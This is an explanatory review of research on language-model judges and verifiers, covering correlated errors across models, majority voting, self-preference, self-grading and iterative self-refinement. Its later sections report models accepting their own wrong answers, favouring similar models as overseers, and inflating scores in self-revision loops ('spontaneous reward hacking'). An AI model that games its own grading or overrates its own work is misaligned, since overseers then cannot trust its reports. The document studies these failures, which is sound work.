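*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) mentions a pilot in which a judge gave 20 responses the same scores in two separate rounds. As the paper points out, regrading with the same instruction cannot reveal errors caused by its wording. To measure those errors, a developer has to reword the instruction and keep the responses the same.

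Sunkavalli's study is more informative because every judge graded every essay three times. Random variation between gradings made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, and consistent disagreements between judges about particular essays made up another 14.3%. When one judge chooses among essays, these two parts are its visible error, and about 65% of that error persists when the judge grades again. The true share is probably higher, because a mistake that all 12 judges make looks like real quality in this analysis. Minimizing the randomness of the judges' output removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between gradings, depending on the judge, but did not remove the judges' severity. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated grading makes an estimate more precise but leaves its bias in place.

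### When repeated votes make a verifier worse

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, repeated grading can lower accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models this by giving each candidate its own probability of being accepted. A majority vote over many gradings then accepts almost every candidate whose probability is above one half and rejects almost all the others.

Suppose half of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts each right answer 90% of the time. It also accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, so 75% of the answers it accepts in a single grading are right. The effect of voting depends on how that 30% is distributed:

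| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted after many votes | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every wrong answer | 0% | 100% |
| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% | 77% |
| 60% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 50% | 67% |

In the last case, half of the wrong answers are ones that the verifier accepts slightly more often than it rejects. A single grading rejects two in five of those, but a vote accepts nearly all of them.

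### Averaging over different judges

A second judge can reduce persistent error if it makes different mistakes. Suppose k equally noisy judges score each candidate, and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. Their average score has the same error variance as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. This effective number can never exceed 1/φ, however many judges there are.

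Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could count as more than 2.6. In the normal model, nine graders whose errors had this correlation would achieve a gain of 1.46, compared with 1.68 if their errors were independent.

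The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt or made the output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In a test closer to best-of-n, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44. Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated, averaging 0.39 compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company, and each of the three most similar pairs contained judges from two different companies.

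Some of this correlation may come from questionable labels, since all the judges appear to err together when the human majority is wrong. But on sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baseline is low because it assumes all wrong options are equally tempting, but that assumption doesn't explain why more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

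Recent work finds the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of another grader's 92 errors on a medical benchmark, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

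Even so, adding judges can improve selection when the alternative is to ask one judge again. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro:

| Scores used | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, one score | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
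| Best judge, five scores with different prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Five most accurate judges, one score each | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

This is compatible with Kohli's result. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.39 count as about two independent ones, which in the normal model raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.44. The formula assumes equally accurate judges, but in Kohli's tests the best judge alone did about as well as the full panel or better, because a majority vote gives weaker judges the same weight as the best one.

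### Candidates that are alike

Candidates can also resemble each other, for instance because they all continue the same half-finished answer. If a share g of the variance in quality is common to the whole pool, selection can use only the rest:

gain = (1 − g)t² eₙ / √((1 − g)t² + s²)

With g = 0.75, the gain falls from 1.25 to 0.39, about what two unrelated candidates would give. Even with a perfect grader, the gain would be only 0.88. The overestimate rises to 1.58 because the errors now have more influence on which candidate is selected.

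Answers that resemble each other may also mislead the grader in the same way. If 75% of the error variance is shared too, the gain is 0.62. Differences in quality and error are then both half as large as with unrelated candidates, so recovery returns to 71%, but of a possible gain that is also half as large.

Independent draws from one generator don't have this correlation once the prompt is fixed. If a generator gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, the normal model represents this by a small t, which has the same effect on the gain.

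*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, gives an idea of how similar candidates can be. It studies selection among prompts rather than answers, and estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model varied less than handwritten or paraphrased ones. The estimate probably reflects both similar quality and shared errors, since all prompts in a pool were tested on the same questions. The preprint says that similarity increases the winner's overestimate, but it also finds that a correction for the full number of prompts is far too large, which suggests that similarity reduces the overestimate.

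### Errors that depend on quality

Let c be the covariance between a candidate's grading error and its true quality. The variance of the scores is then t² + s² + 2c, and

gain = (t² + c) eₙ / √(t² + s² + 2c)

An answer that is 1 point better scores 1 + c/t² points higher on average. With t = s = 1 and c = −0.5, that is only half a point, and the gain falls to 0.88. If c is below −t², better answers get lower scores on average, and selection does worse than a random pick. This can't happen with t = s = 1, because c can't be below −ts. With t = 1, s = 2 and c = −1.5, it does happen, and the gain is −0.62.

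A negative covariance isn't always harmful. A grader that halves every difference in quality but makes no other errors still ranks all candidates correctly and achieves the full gain of 1.77. Halving the differences does harm only when the grader also makes other errors, because those errors then have more influence on the ranking.

Sunkavalli found signs of such compression. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human reference on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But regression to the mean in the human scores would produce the same pattern. To check for this, Sunkavalli sorted English essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges' scores with a second rater's. The compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, was absent in one and was reversed in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction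 from one task will work on another.

For a grader that accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, c equals −t²(1 − a + f). It is negative for every imperfect grader, and it falls below −t² when the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Anything that makes a grader accept more wrong answers therefore lowers c, including a tendency to make the same mistakes as the generator.

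Kim and colleagues show that when a judge marks answers against its own, it accepts any wrong answer that matches its own mistake. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as in the study's data, the judge accepts 24% of the generator's wrong answers. If the two models chose at random among three wrong options, it would accept 13%. In the study's tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

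Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes. The measure is 0 if the models agree no more than this, and 1 if they always agree with full confidence. Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Among models of equal accuracy, those more similar to the judge got higher marks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice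 versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They caution that their results don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

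## When a model grades its own answers

Developers often let a model grade its own answers because this requires no second model. However, similar models make similar errors, and no grader is more similar to the generator than the generator itself. The main risk is that the model accepts its own wrong answers, which can happen for three reasons.

### Blind spots, self-preference and poor grading

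Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. The final price is 4% below the original, but a model answers that the price hasn't changed.

A *shared blind spot* is a mistake that the generator tends to make and the grader tends to miss, for the same reason. In this case, the model again assumes when grading that the two changes cancel out, so it would accept the same wrong answer from any author.

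*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. For example, a model might give its own wrong answer 7 out of 10 but give 5 to another model's answer that makes the same mistake in different words.

The third possibility is that the model is a poor grader. If it can't follow percentage problems well enough to judge them, it may accept most confident-sounding answers, including wrong ones it would never have written.

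A model can also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. If the price fell by 4% and the model wrote that, it would be correct to choose its own answer over another model's "unchanged".

Self-preference and shared blind spots affect best-of-n differently. If self-preference adds the same amount to the score of every answer the model wrote, it doesn't change which answer is selected when all the candidates come from that model. It still inflates the winning score, and it distorts the choice when candidates come from several models. A shared blind spot distorts the choice even when one model wrote all the candidates, because it raises the scores of wrong answers relative to right ones.

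Self-preference can also vary among a model's own answers. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), graders tend to score text higher when it resembles what they would generate. When a model grades its own candidates, this favours the most typical answer, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is a common mistake.

If the grader only accepts or rejects, self-preference makes accepted answers less reliable even when it favors right and wrong answers equally. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and self-preference triples the odds of acceptance for both. The acceptance rates rise to 96% and 56%. If half of the answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75% to 63%.

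### The argument against self-grading

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that grades its own wrong answer is often wrong for the same reason as when it wrote the answer.
2. Answers that are wrong for this reason pass the grader.
3. Self-grading therefore improves the answers less than an equally accurate independent grader would.

The conclusion depends on what "equally accurate" means. If two graders accept the same share of a generator's right answers to a prompt and the same share of its wrong ones, they are equally useful on that prompt, even if one of them is the generator. So the conclusion must be about graders that are equally accurate on the task in general but differ on this generator's answers.

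The difference can be large. Suppose the grader solves each problem itself, finds the right answer as often as the generator does, and accepts a candidate if their final answers match. Suppose also that in self-grading, all wrong attempts at a problem lead to the same wrong answer, while with an independent grader, two wrong attempts match only a quarter of the time. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right in each case.

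| Generator's success rate on the prompt | Self-grading | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% |

If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the self-grader accepts right answers at rate p and wrong ones at rate 1 − p, so grading squares the odds that an answer is right. Like a majority vote, self-grading improves results on prompts that the model usually gets right and worsens them on prompts that it usually gets wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of prompt, self-grading would leave average accuracy at 50%, while the independent grader would raise it to 66%.

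Real graders see the candidate answer and can check its steps, so they may do better than this. Whether they do depends on how often they repeat the mistakes they made when answering and so accept wrong answers.

### Whether models repeat and accept their own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both premises on questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, then judged answers in a fresh conversation without being told who had written them.

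To test whether models repeat their mistakes, the researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that wrote each one solve the question again without seeing its first answer. The second attempt was right 8.3% of the time. In 75.7% of cases, it repeated the first mistake or was compatible with it, and in the remaining 16.0% it made a different error or gave no clear answer. This supports the first premise, at least for these questions. The share of repeated mistakes may depend on the sampling settings, because a model whose output has little randomness repeats careless slips as well as misconceptions.

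For the second premise, every model judged wrong answers from all six, which gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 answers. Simply comparing acceptance rates would be misleading, because some models accept almost anything and some write especially plausible errors. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model:

log odds of acceptance = verifier + author + dataset + own answer + random effects

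The verifier term accounts for each verifier's general leniency, and the author term for how plausible a model's errors are to all verifiers. The own-answer term applies only when the verifier and author are the same model, and it has a separate value for each verifier. The random effects account for differences between questions, between individual inputs, and in how lenient each verifier is on each question. If a verifier accepts every wrong answer to a question, the verifier-by-question effect absorbs that leniency. The own-answer term therefore measures only a verifier's extra leniency towards its own errors.

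All six verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

The estimate doesn't identify the cause, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier could accept its own error because it makes the same mistake again or because it favours its own style. They therefore drew a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half of them right, and measured how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than those of other models:

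| Verifier | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers, in points | Extra acceptance of own right answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Average | 17.6 | 10.5 |

The average difference between the columns is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain why it accepts its own errors. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the extra leniency. Without Gemma-4, the average difference falls to 3.3 points. When the researchers expressed the differences as odds ratios, none of the six was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

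The second column also doesn't prove that models favour their own style. A verifier that solves the question again will usually reach its earlier answer and accept it, whether that answer is right or wrong. It would then accept its own right answers more often than other models' right answers, even if it had no preference for its own style.

The results may not carry over to other tasks or stronger models. These verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers and were wrong in almost half their judgments. When the researchers replaced the image with a similar one, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers they had accepted before. In a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

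### Brilliant's information-theoretic version

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, uses information theory to set out when self-grading reveals little about correctness. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. It uses four variables:

- G is the generator's answer.
- T records whether the answer is right.
- S is the score that the grader gives it.
- Z is the blind spot, meaning the kind of problem on which the model tends to fail.

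The mutual information I(T; S | G) measures, in bits, how much the score reveals about correctness to someone who already knows the answer. Brilliant assumes that once the answer and the blind spot are known, the score reveals nothing more about correctness. It follows that

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

The proof splits the information that S and Z provide together in two ways:

I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; Z | G) + I(T; S | G, Z)

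I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; S | G) + I(T; Z | G, S)

The last term in the first line is zero by assumption, so the total equals I(T; Z | G). The last term in the second line can't be negative, so I(T; S | G) is at most the total.

The proof is correct, but the significance of the result depends on how Z is defined. If Z records whether the answer is right, the assumption holds automatically and the bound is trivial, since no score can give more information about whether the answer is right than Z already does. If Z is only the topic of the question, the assumption is very strong, because it rules out any grader that ever catches an arithmetic error by redoing the sum.

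Brilliant concedes that Z has to be fixed in advance and that the theorem doesn't show that the limit is small. He suggests using a published list of 17 error types, such as computation errors. But if researchers assign an error type only to wrong answers, the type reveals that the answer is wrong, and the bound is uninformative again. To avoid this, they would need to classify the problems before seeing the answers.

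*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* also argues that repeated self-critiques can't exceed the same limit. The February version assumed only that each critique is uninformative by itself, which isn't enough. Suppose the first critique is a coin flip, and the second repeats its verdict if the answer is right and reverses it if the answer is wrong. The answer is then right exactly when the two verdicts match, even though neither verdict is informative by itself. The April version rules out such cases by assuming that the critiques are jointly uninformative.

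Another result in the February version is easier to apply because it uses a rate that developers can measure. If a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/f. Jin and colleagues measured a share of 71.0%, which makes the factor at most 1.41, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right has at most a 58% chance after acceptance. This limit applies to any grader, including an independent one.

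The two versions also differ on whether a fresh conversation helps. According to Brilliant, Tsui (2025) found that 14 models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they could correct identical errors in text from an outside source. The February version claims that grading in a fresh conversation partly removes this blind spot, while the April version calls this a heuristic that still needs testing. The models in *Verification Mirage* graded in fresh conversations and were still more lenient towards their own errors, so a fresh conversation does not solve the whole problem.

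### How much self-grading improves accuracy

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-grading with grading by other models. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Each grader reasoned step by step before calling a solution correct or incorrect.

*Verifier gain* is the share of solutions the verifier accepts that are right, minus the share of all solutions that are right. If 60% of all solutions and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

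Among the 21 models that were trained further after pretraining, Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model graded itself, larger when it graded other models in its family, and largest when it graded models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from grading themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

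This pattern is consistent with the argument against self-grading, but it could also arise because strong solvers leave less room for improvement. The gain from verification can't exceed the share of solutions that are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones adds 25 points for a solver that is right half the time, but only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that grades itself is grading a strong solver, while many of the solvers from other families are weaker. The few problems that a strong model gets wrong also tend to be hard, so any verifier is more likely to misjudge solutions to them. A fairer test would keep the solver fixed and compare verifiers that are equally accurate on solutions from third parties.

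Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions and produced smaller gains when the solutions were more alike. This is closer to a direct test of shared reasoning. However, two strong models will also write similar solutions because both are usually right, and a strong solver has less room to improve.

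The size of the gains is also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues calculated them over whole benchmarks, where a verifier can score well just by recognising easy problems. To check their measure, they had 12 models generate solutions to each problem until a verifier accepted one, with a limit of ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted which of the 144 solver-verifier pairs improved most, and it did so more accurately with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but does not show that a calculated gain of 15 points would improve accuracy by 15 points in practice.

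### Reasoning models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from self-grading because they already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-grading, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something.

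Suppose a model drafts 100 solutions, 40 of them wrong. It checks each one before finishing, and catches and fixes half of the wrong ones. That leaves 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones that passed the check. If the check makes the same errors each time, running it again as a separate grading step catches none of the 20. The model then appears to be useless at grading its own work, even though its checking has halved the number of mistakes. An independent grader that detects half of all wrong solutions would still catch 10 of the 20.

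On this explanation, self-checking helps, but the model has already done it before grading begins. The evidence for this is thin. Writing "wait" does not prove that a model checked anything or changed its answer. The model families also differ in accuracy, which affects how much grading can add.

After reasoning training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-grading, but they gained more from grading solutions by other model families. They also became better solvers, which left fewer mistakes to catch, so this comparison doesn't isolate why self-grading helped less. A more direct experiment would prevent a model from checking its work while it solves, then test whether separate self-grading becomes more useful.

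### The dispute over self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own news summaries. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. But a news article has no single correct summary, so it is hard to tell how much of this preference is deserved.

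Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs because the answers can be checked. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position would not decide the result.

The researchers looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs and it always chooses those, choosing its own answer in 86% of the other four lowers the first figure only from 100% to about 97%.

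The first figure is a poor measure of the model's ability to judge, because in that example a model that always chose its own answer without reading either one would be right 96% of the time. Their finding that better generators are better judges has the same problem, since every pair included the judge's own answer. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence for this claim. They found that stronger solvers also verified other models' solutions more accurately.

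The 86% figure has a different weakness. It comes from questions that the judge got wrong, and the judge may be unable to recognise the right answer to those questions no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model whose answer was also worse. The judge then compared each answer with the reference. They defined self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own answer minus the probability that it votes for the other model's.

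The results varied widely. This selection is from the 16 models and nine datasets they tested:

| Judge | Task | Questions | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 99 | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 145 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
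| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, though about half of the experiments still found a statistically significant preference. The average can hide large effects in individual models, because models that favoured other models' worse answers offset those that favoured their own. On the mathematics problems, accounting for the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.8%. Qwen2.5-72B still scored 20 points above its control, but this result came from only 20 questions.

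When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for their own. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were worse, so this result depends on its labels. Language models also supplied the labels for translation and other open-ended tasks.

The control removes the effects of both poor grading and shared blind spots. If the other model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge accepts both answers for the same reason, and the subtraction cancels that effect. The results were consistent when the comparison used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, which comes closest to isolating authorship and style.

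Self-grading exposes a developer to all of the judge's errors. Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own answer 62% of the time when that answer is worse, and all of those votes do harm, including the ones it would also have cast for another model's answer. A judge with no self-preference can therefore still be a poor choice for grading its own answers.

The two studies also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that it did not consistently reduce the excess over the control, and that it increased the excess for the Qwen models. Both findings can be true if reasoning helps a judge reject wrong answers in general but doesn't reduce its preference for its own wrong answers over others'.

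Researchers can also measure self-preference by giving the judge pairs of equally good answers and checking whether it consistently picks its own. This works for tasks without a right answer, but someone has to establish that the answers are equally good. If a model that favors the same kinds of answers as the judge does the rating, it may rate a slightly worse answer by the judge as equal, which would hide part of the bias. This method also can't detect shared blind spots, because those affect choices between right and wrong answers.

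### Whether checking is easier than writing

One objection is that a model may be able to check an answer it can't reliably write. Solving a Sudoku takes a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original clues. The grader then uses a different procedure from the generator, so it won't necessarily repeat the generator's mistakes.

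Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found a similar pattern in self-correction, which works in tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers can be broken into parts.

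An easier check helps only if the grader uses it. A grader can check a matrix product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, which takes far less work than recalculating the product. Lu and colleagues, however, treat matrix multiplication as a task with no shortcut for checking.

Jin and colleagues designed a method, MirageCheck, that makes a model perform a narrower check instead of solving the whole problem again. It reviews only answers that the model has already accepted:

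1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer.
2. Without seeing the image, it writes a question about a visual detail that would distinguish the two answers.
3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that question from the image, without seeing either of the original answers.
4. It decides which original answer the observation supports, without knowing which came first. If this isn't the first answer, the method withdraws the acceptance.

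MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. Rejecting more answers would be enough to lower that rate, but balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right and wrong answers, also rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. On the hardest of the five datasets, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8%, no better than ordinary self-grading. Changing the procedure can therefore make a model better at grading its own answers, but these graders were still weak.

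### Whether another grader would be better

The generator may also be the best grader available. The argument for an independent grader applies when the two are equally accurate, but a developer who already uses the strongest model may have only weaker ones to choose from. Suppose the generator is right half the time. When it grades itself, it accepts 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, so 67% of accepted answers are right. If a weaker independent model accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, only 60% of accepted answers are right. A developer choosing between them needs to measure both rates on the generator's own answers, because a test on other models' answers would miss the mistakes that the generator makes both when answering and when grading.

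A different model may also share the generator's errors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model or family for evaluation, but warns that bias may persist because training data overlap. Kim and colleagues measured a 60% overlap in wrong answers. In the earlier example of a grader that solves each problem itself, that overlap would give an average accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for self-grading and 66% for the independent grader. The second model would still help, but much less than an independent one.

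Brilliant notes that his theorem doesn't cover proof checkers and programs that run tests, because they can determine independently whether an answer is correct. For tests, this holds only if they reflect the task correctly. A model that misreads a programming task can write faulty code and tests that the code passes.

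## When a model revises its answer and grades each revision

In best-of-n selection, the generator writes each candidate without access to the grader's scores for the others. In *self-refinement*, a model criticises its own answer, revises it and grades the result, often several times. Each revision is based on the previous version and the grader's comments, so it can raise the score by improving the answer or by increasing the grader's error.

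### How the loop works

A typical loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft and scores it.
2. It comments on the draft's faults.
3. It rewrites the draft in response to the comments.
4. It scores the revision.
5. The loop keeps one of the two versions and returns to step 2.

Loops differ mainly in step 5. Some always keep the revision, while others keep it only if it scores higher. A loop can end after a fixed number of rounds, when the model marks the answer as finished, or when the answer passes an outside check.

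Suppose the grader overrates vivid description in essays. In best-of-n, some candidates happen to be more vivid than others, and selection favours them. In a revision loop, the writer adds more vivid description in response to the grader's comments. The next revision starts from an essay that already has too much, so most of the grader's persistent error carries over, and the revision may add to it.

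### A one-round model

The numbers in the following illustrative model don't come from an experiment. A revision changes the answer's true quality by an amount drawn from a standard normal distribution. Independently, it changes the grader's error by a normally distributed amount with mean m and standard deviation 1. The loop keeps the revision only if the score rises.

The mean m is the drift. If m = 0, a revision is as likely to lower the grader's error as to raise it. If m is positive, the comments lead the writer to make changes that the grader overrates.

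The change in score is the sum of the two changes, so it is normal with mean m and variance 2. If the score changes by d, the expected change in quality is (d − m)/2, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation. Averaging over all revisions, with rejected ones counted as no change, gives

gain in score = m Φ(m/√2) + √2 φ(m/√2)

gain in quality = φ(m/√2) / √2

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it is below x.

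| Drift (m) | Revisions kept | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Kept revisions that are better than the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 | 0.22 | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | 0.10 | 54% |

Without drift, half of the gain in score is real. With a drift of m = 1, the score rises more than twice as much, but only 18% of that gain is real. Quality rises less than it does without drift because the loop keeps more revisions that made the answer worse. If m were very large, the loop would keep every revision, and the average change in quality would be zero.

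A developer who knew m could keep a revision only if its score rose by more than m. With m = 1, this restores the gain in quality to 0.28. The rule corrects the choice between the original and the revision, but the score would still rise by 1.06, which overstates the gain in quality.

### Why drift can accumulate

If every round worked in the same way, the gains would add up. After five rounds with m = 1, the score would be 6.0 higher and quality 1.1 higher, so the grader's error would have grown by 4.9. Even with m = 0, the error would have grown by 1.4, because the loop tends to keep revisions whose errors raise their scores and then builds on them. Best-of-n returns one candidate with one error, so the errors of different candidates don't add up.

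In practice, rounds are unlikely to offer equal room for improvement. The first revision may fix the obvious faults, and later changes are then more likely to do harm. Suppose the average revision lowers quality by 0.5. With m = 0, the loop still raises quality by 0.08 per round because it rejects most of the harmful revisions. With m = 1, quality falls by 0.05 per round while the score rises by 0.85, so a developer who watched only the score would think the loop with m = 1 worked better.

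### Early experiments with essays and translations

Two experiments from 2024 measured how scores inflate when a model grades its own revisions. Developers have since replaced the models involved, but later work still builds on the experiments.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the new version always replaced the old one. After five rounds, three human raters scored each version by the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

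GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5 then scored its revisions much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the exception, with both sets of scores rising throughout. The human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

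Selection can't explain this gap, because the loop kept every revision. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge relied on the same misleading shortcuts because they were the same model. But they also had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy would have relied on the same shortcuts, so they can't fully explain the gap, and something in the conversation must have contributed.

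The researchers let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. This suggests that sharing the same history matters more than having a long one, but with 23 essays per setting, the test could easily have missed a smaller gap.

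GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and human scores for its essays rose in later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models in a loop that kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. The main task was to translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus a reference score, which usually came from a program that compared the translation with a correct one.

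Self-bias grew over ten rounds in all six models. To check this result, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models:

| Model | Self-bias of first drafts | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The translations improved on automatic measures of fluency and clarity but not measurably in the student's scores, so the loop made the English read better without making it more accurate.

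In one example, the source sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote instead that four healthy rats had developed diabetes. After two revisions that changed little but the wording, GPT-4 gave its sentence a perfect score of 0, while the human score was still −11. Because 0 is the top of the scale, no later revision could score higher and replace the mistaken version.

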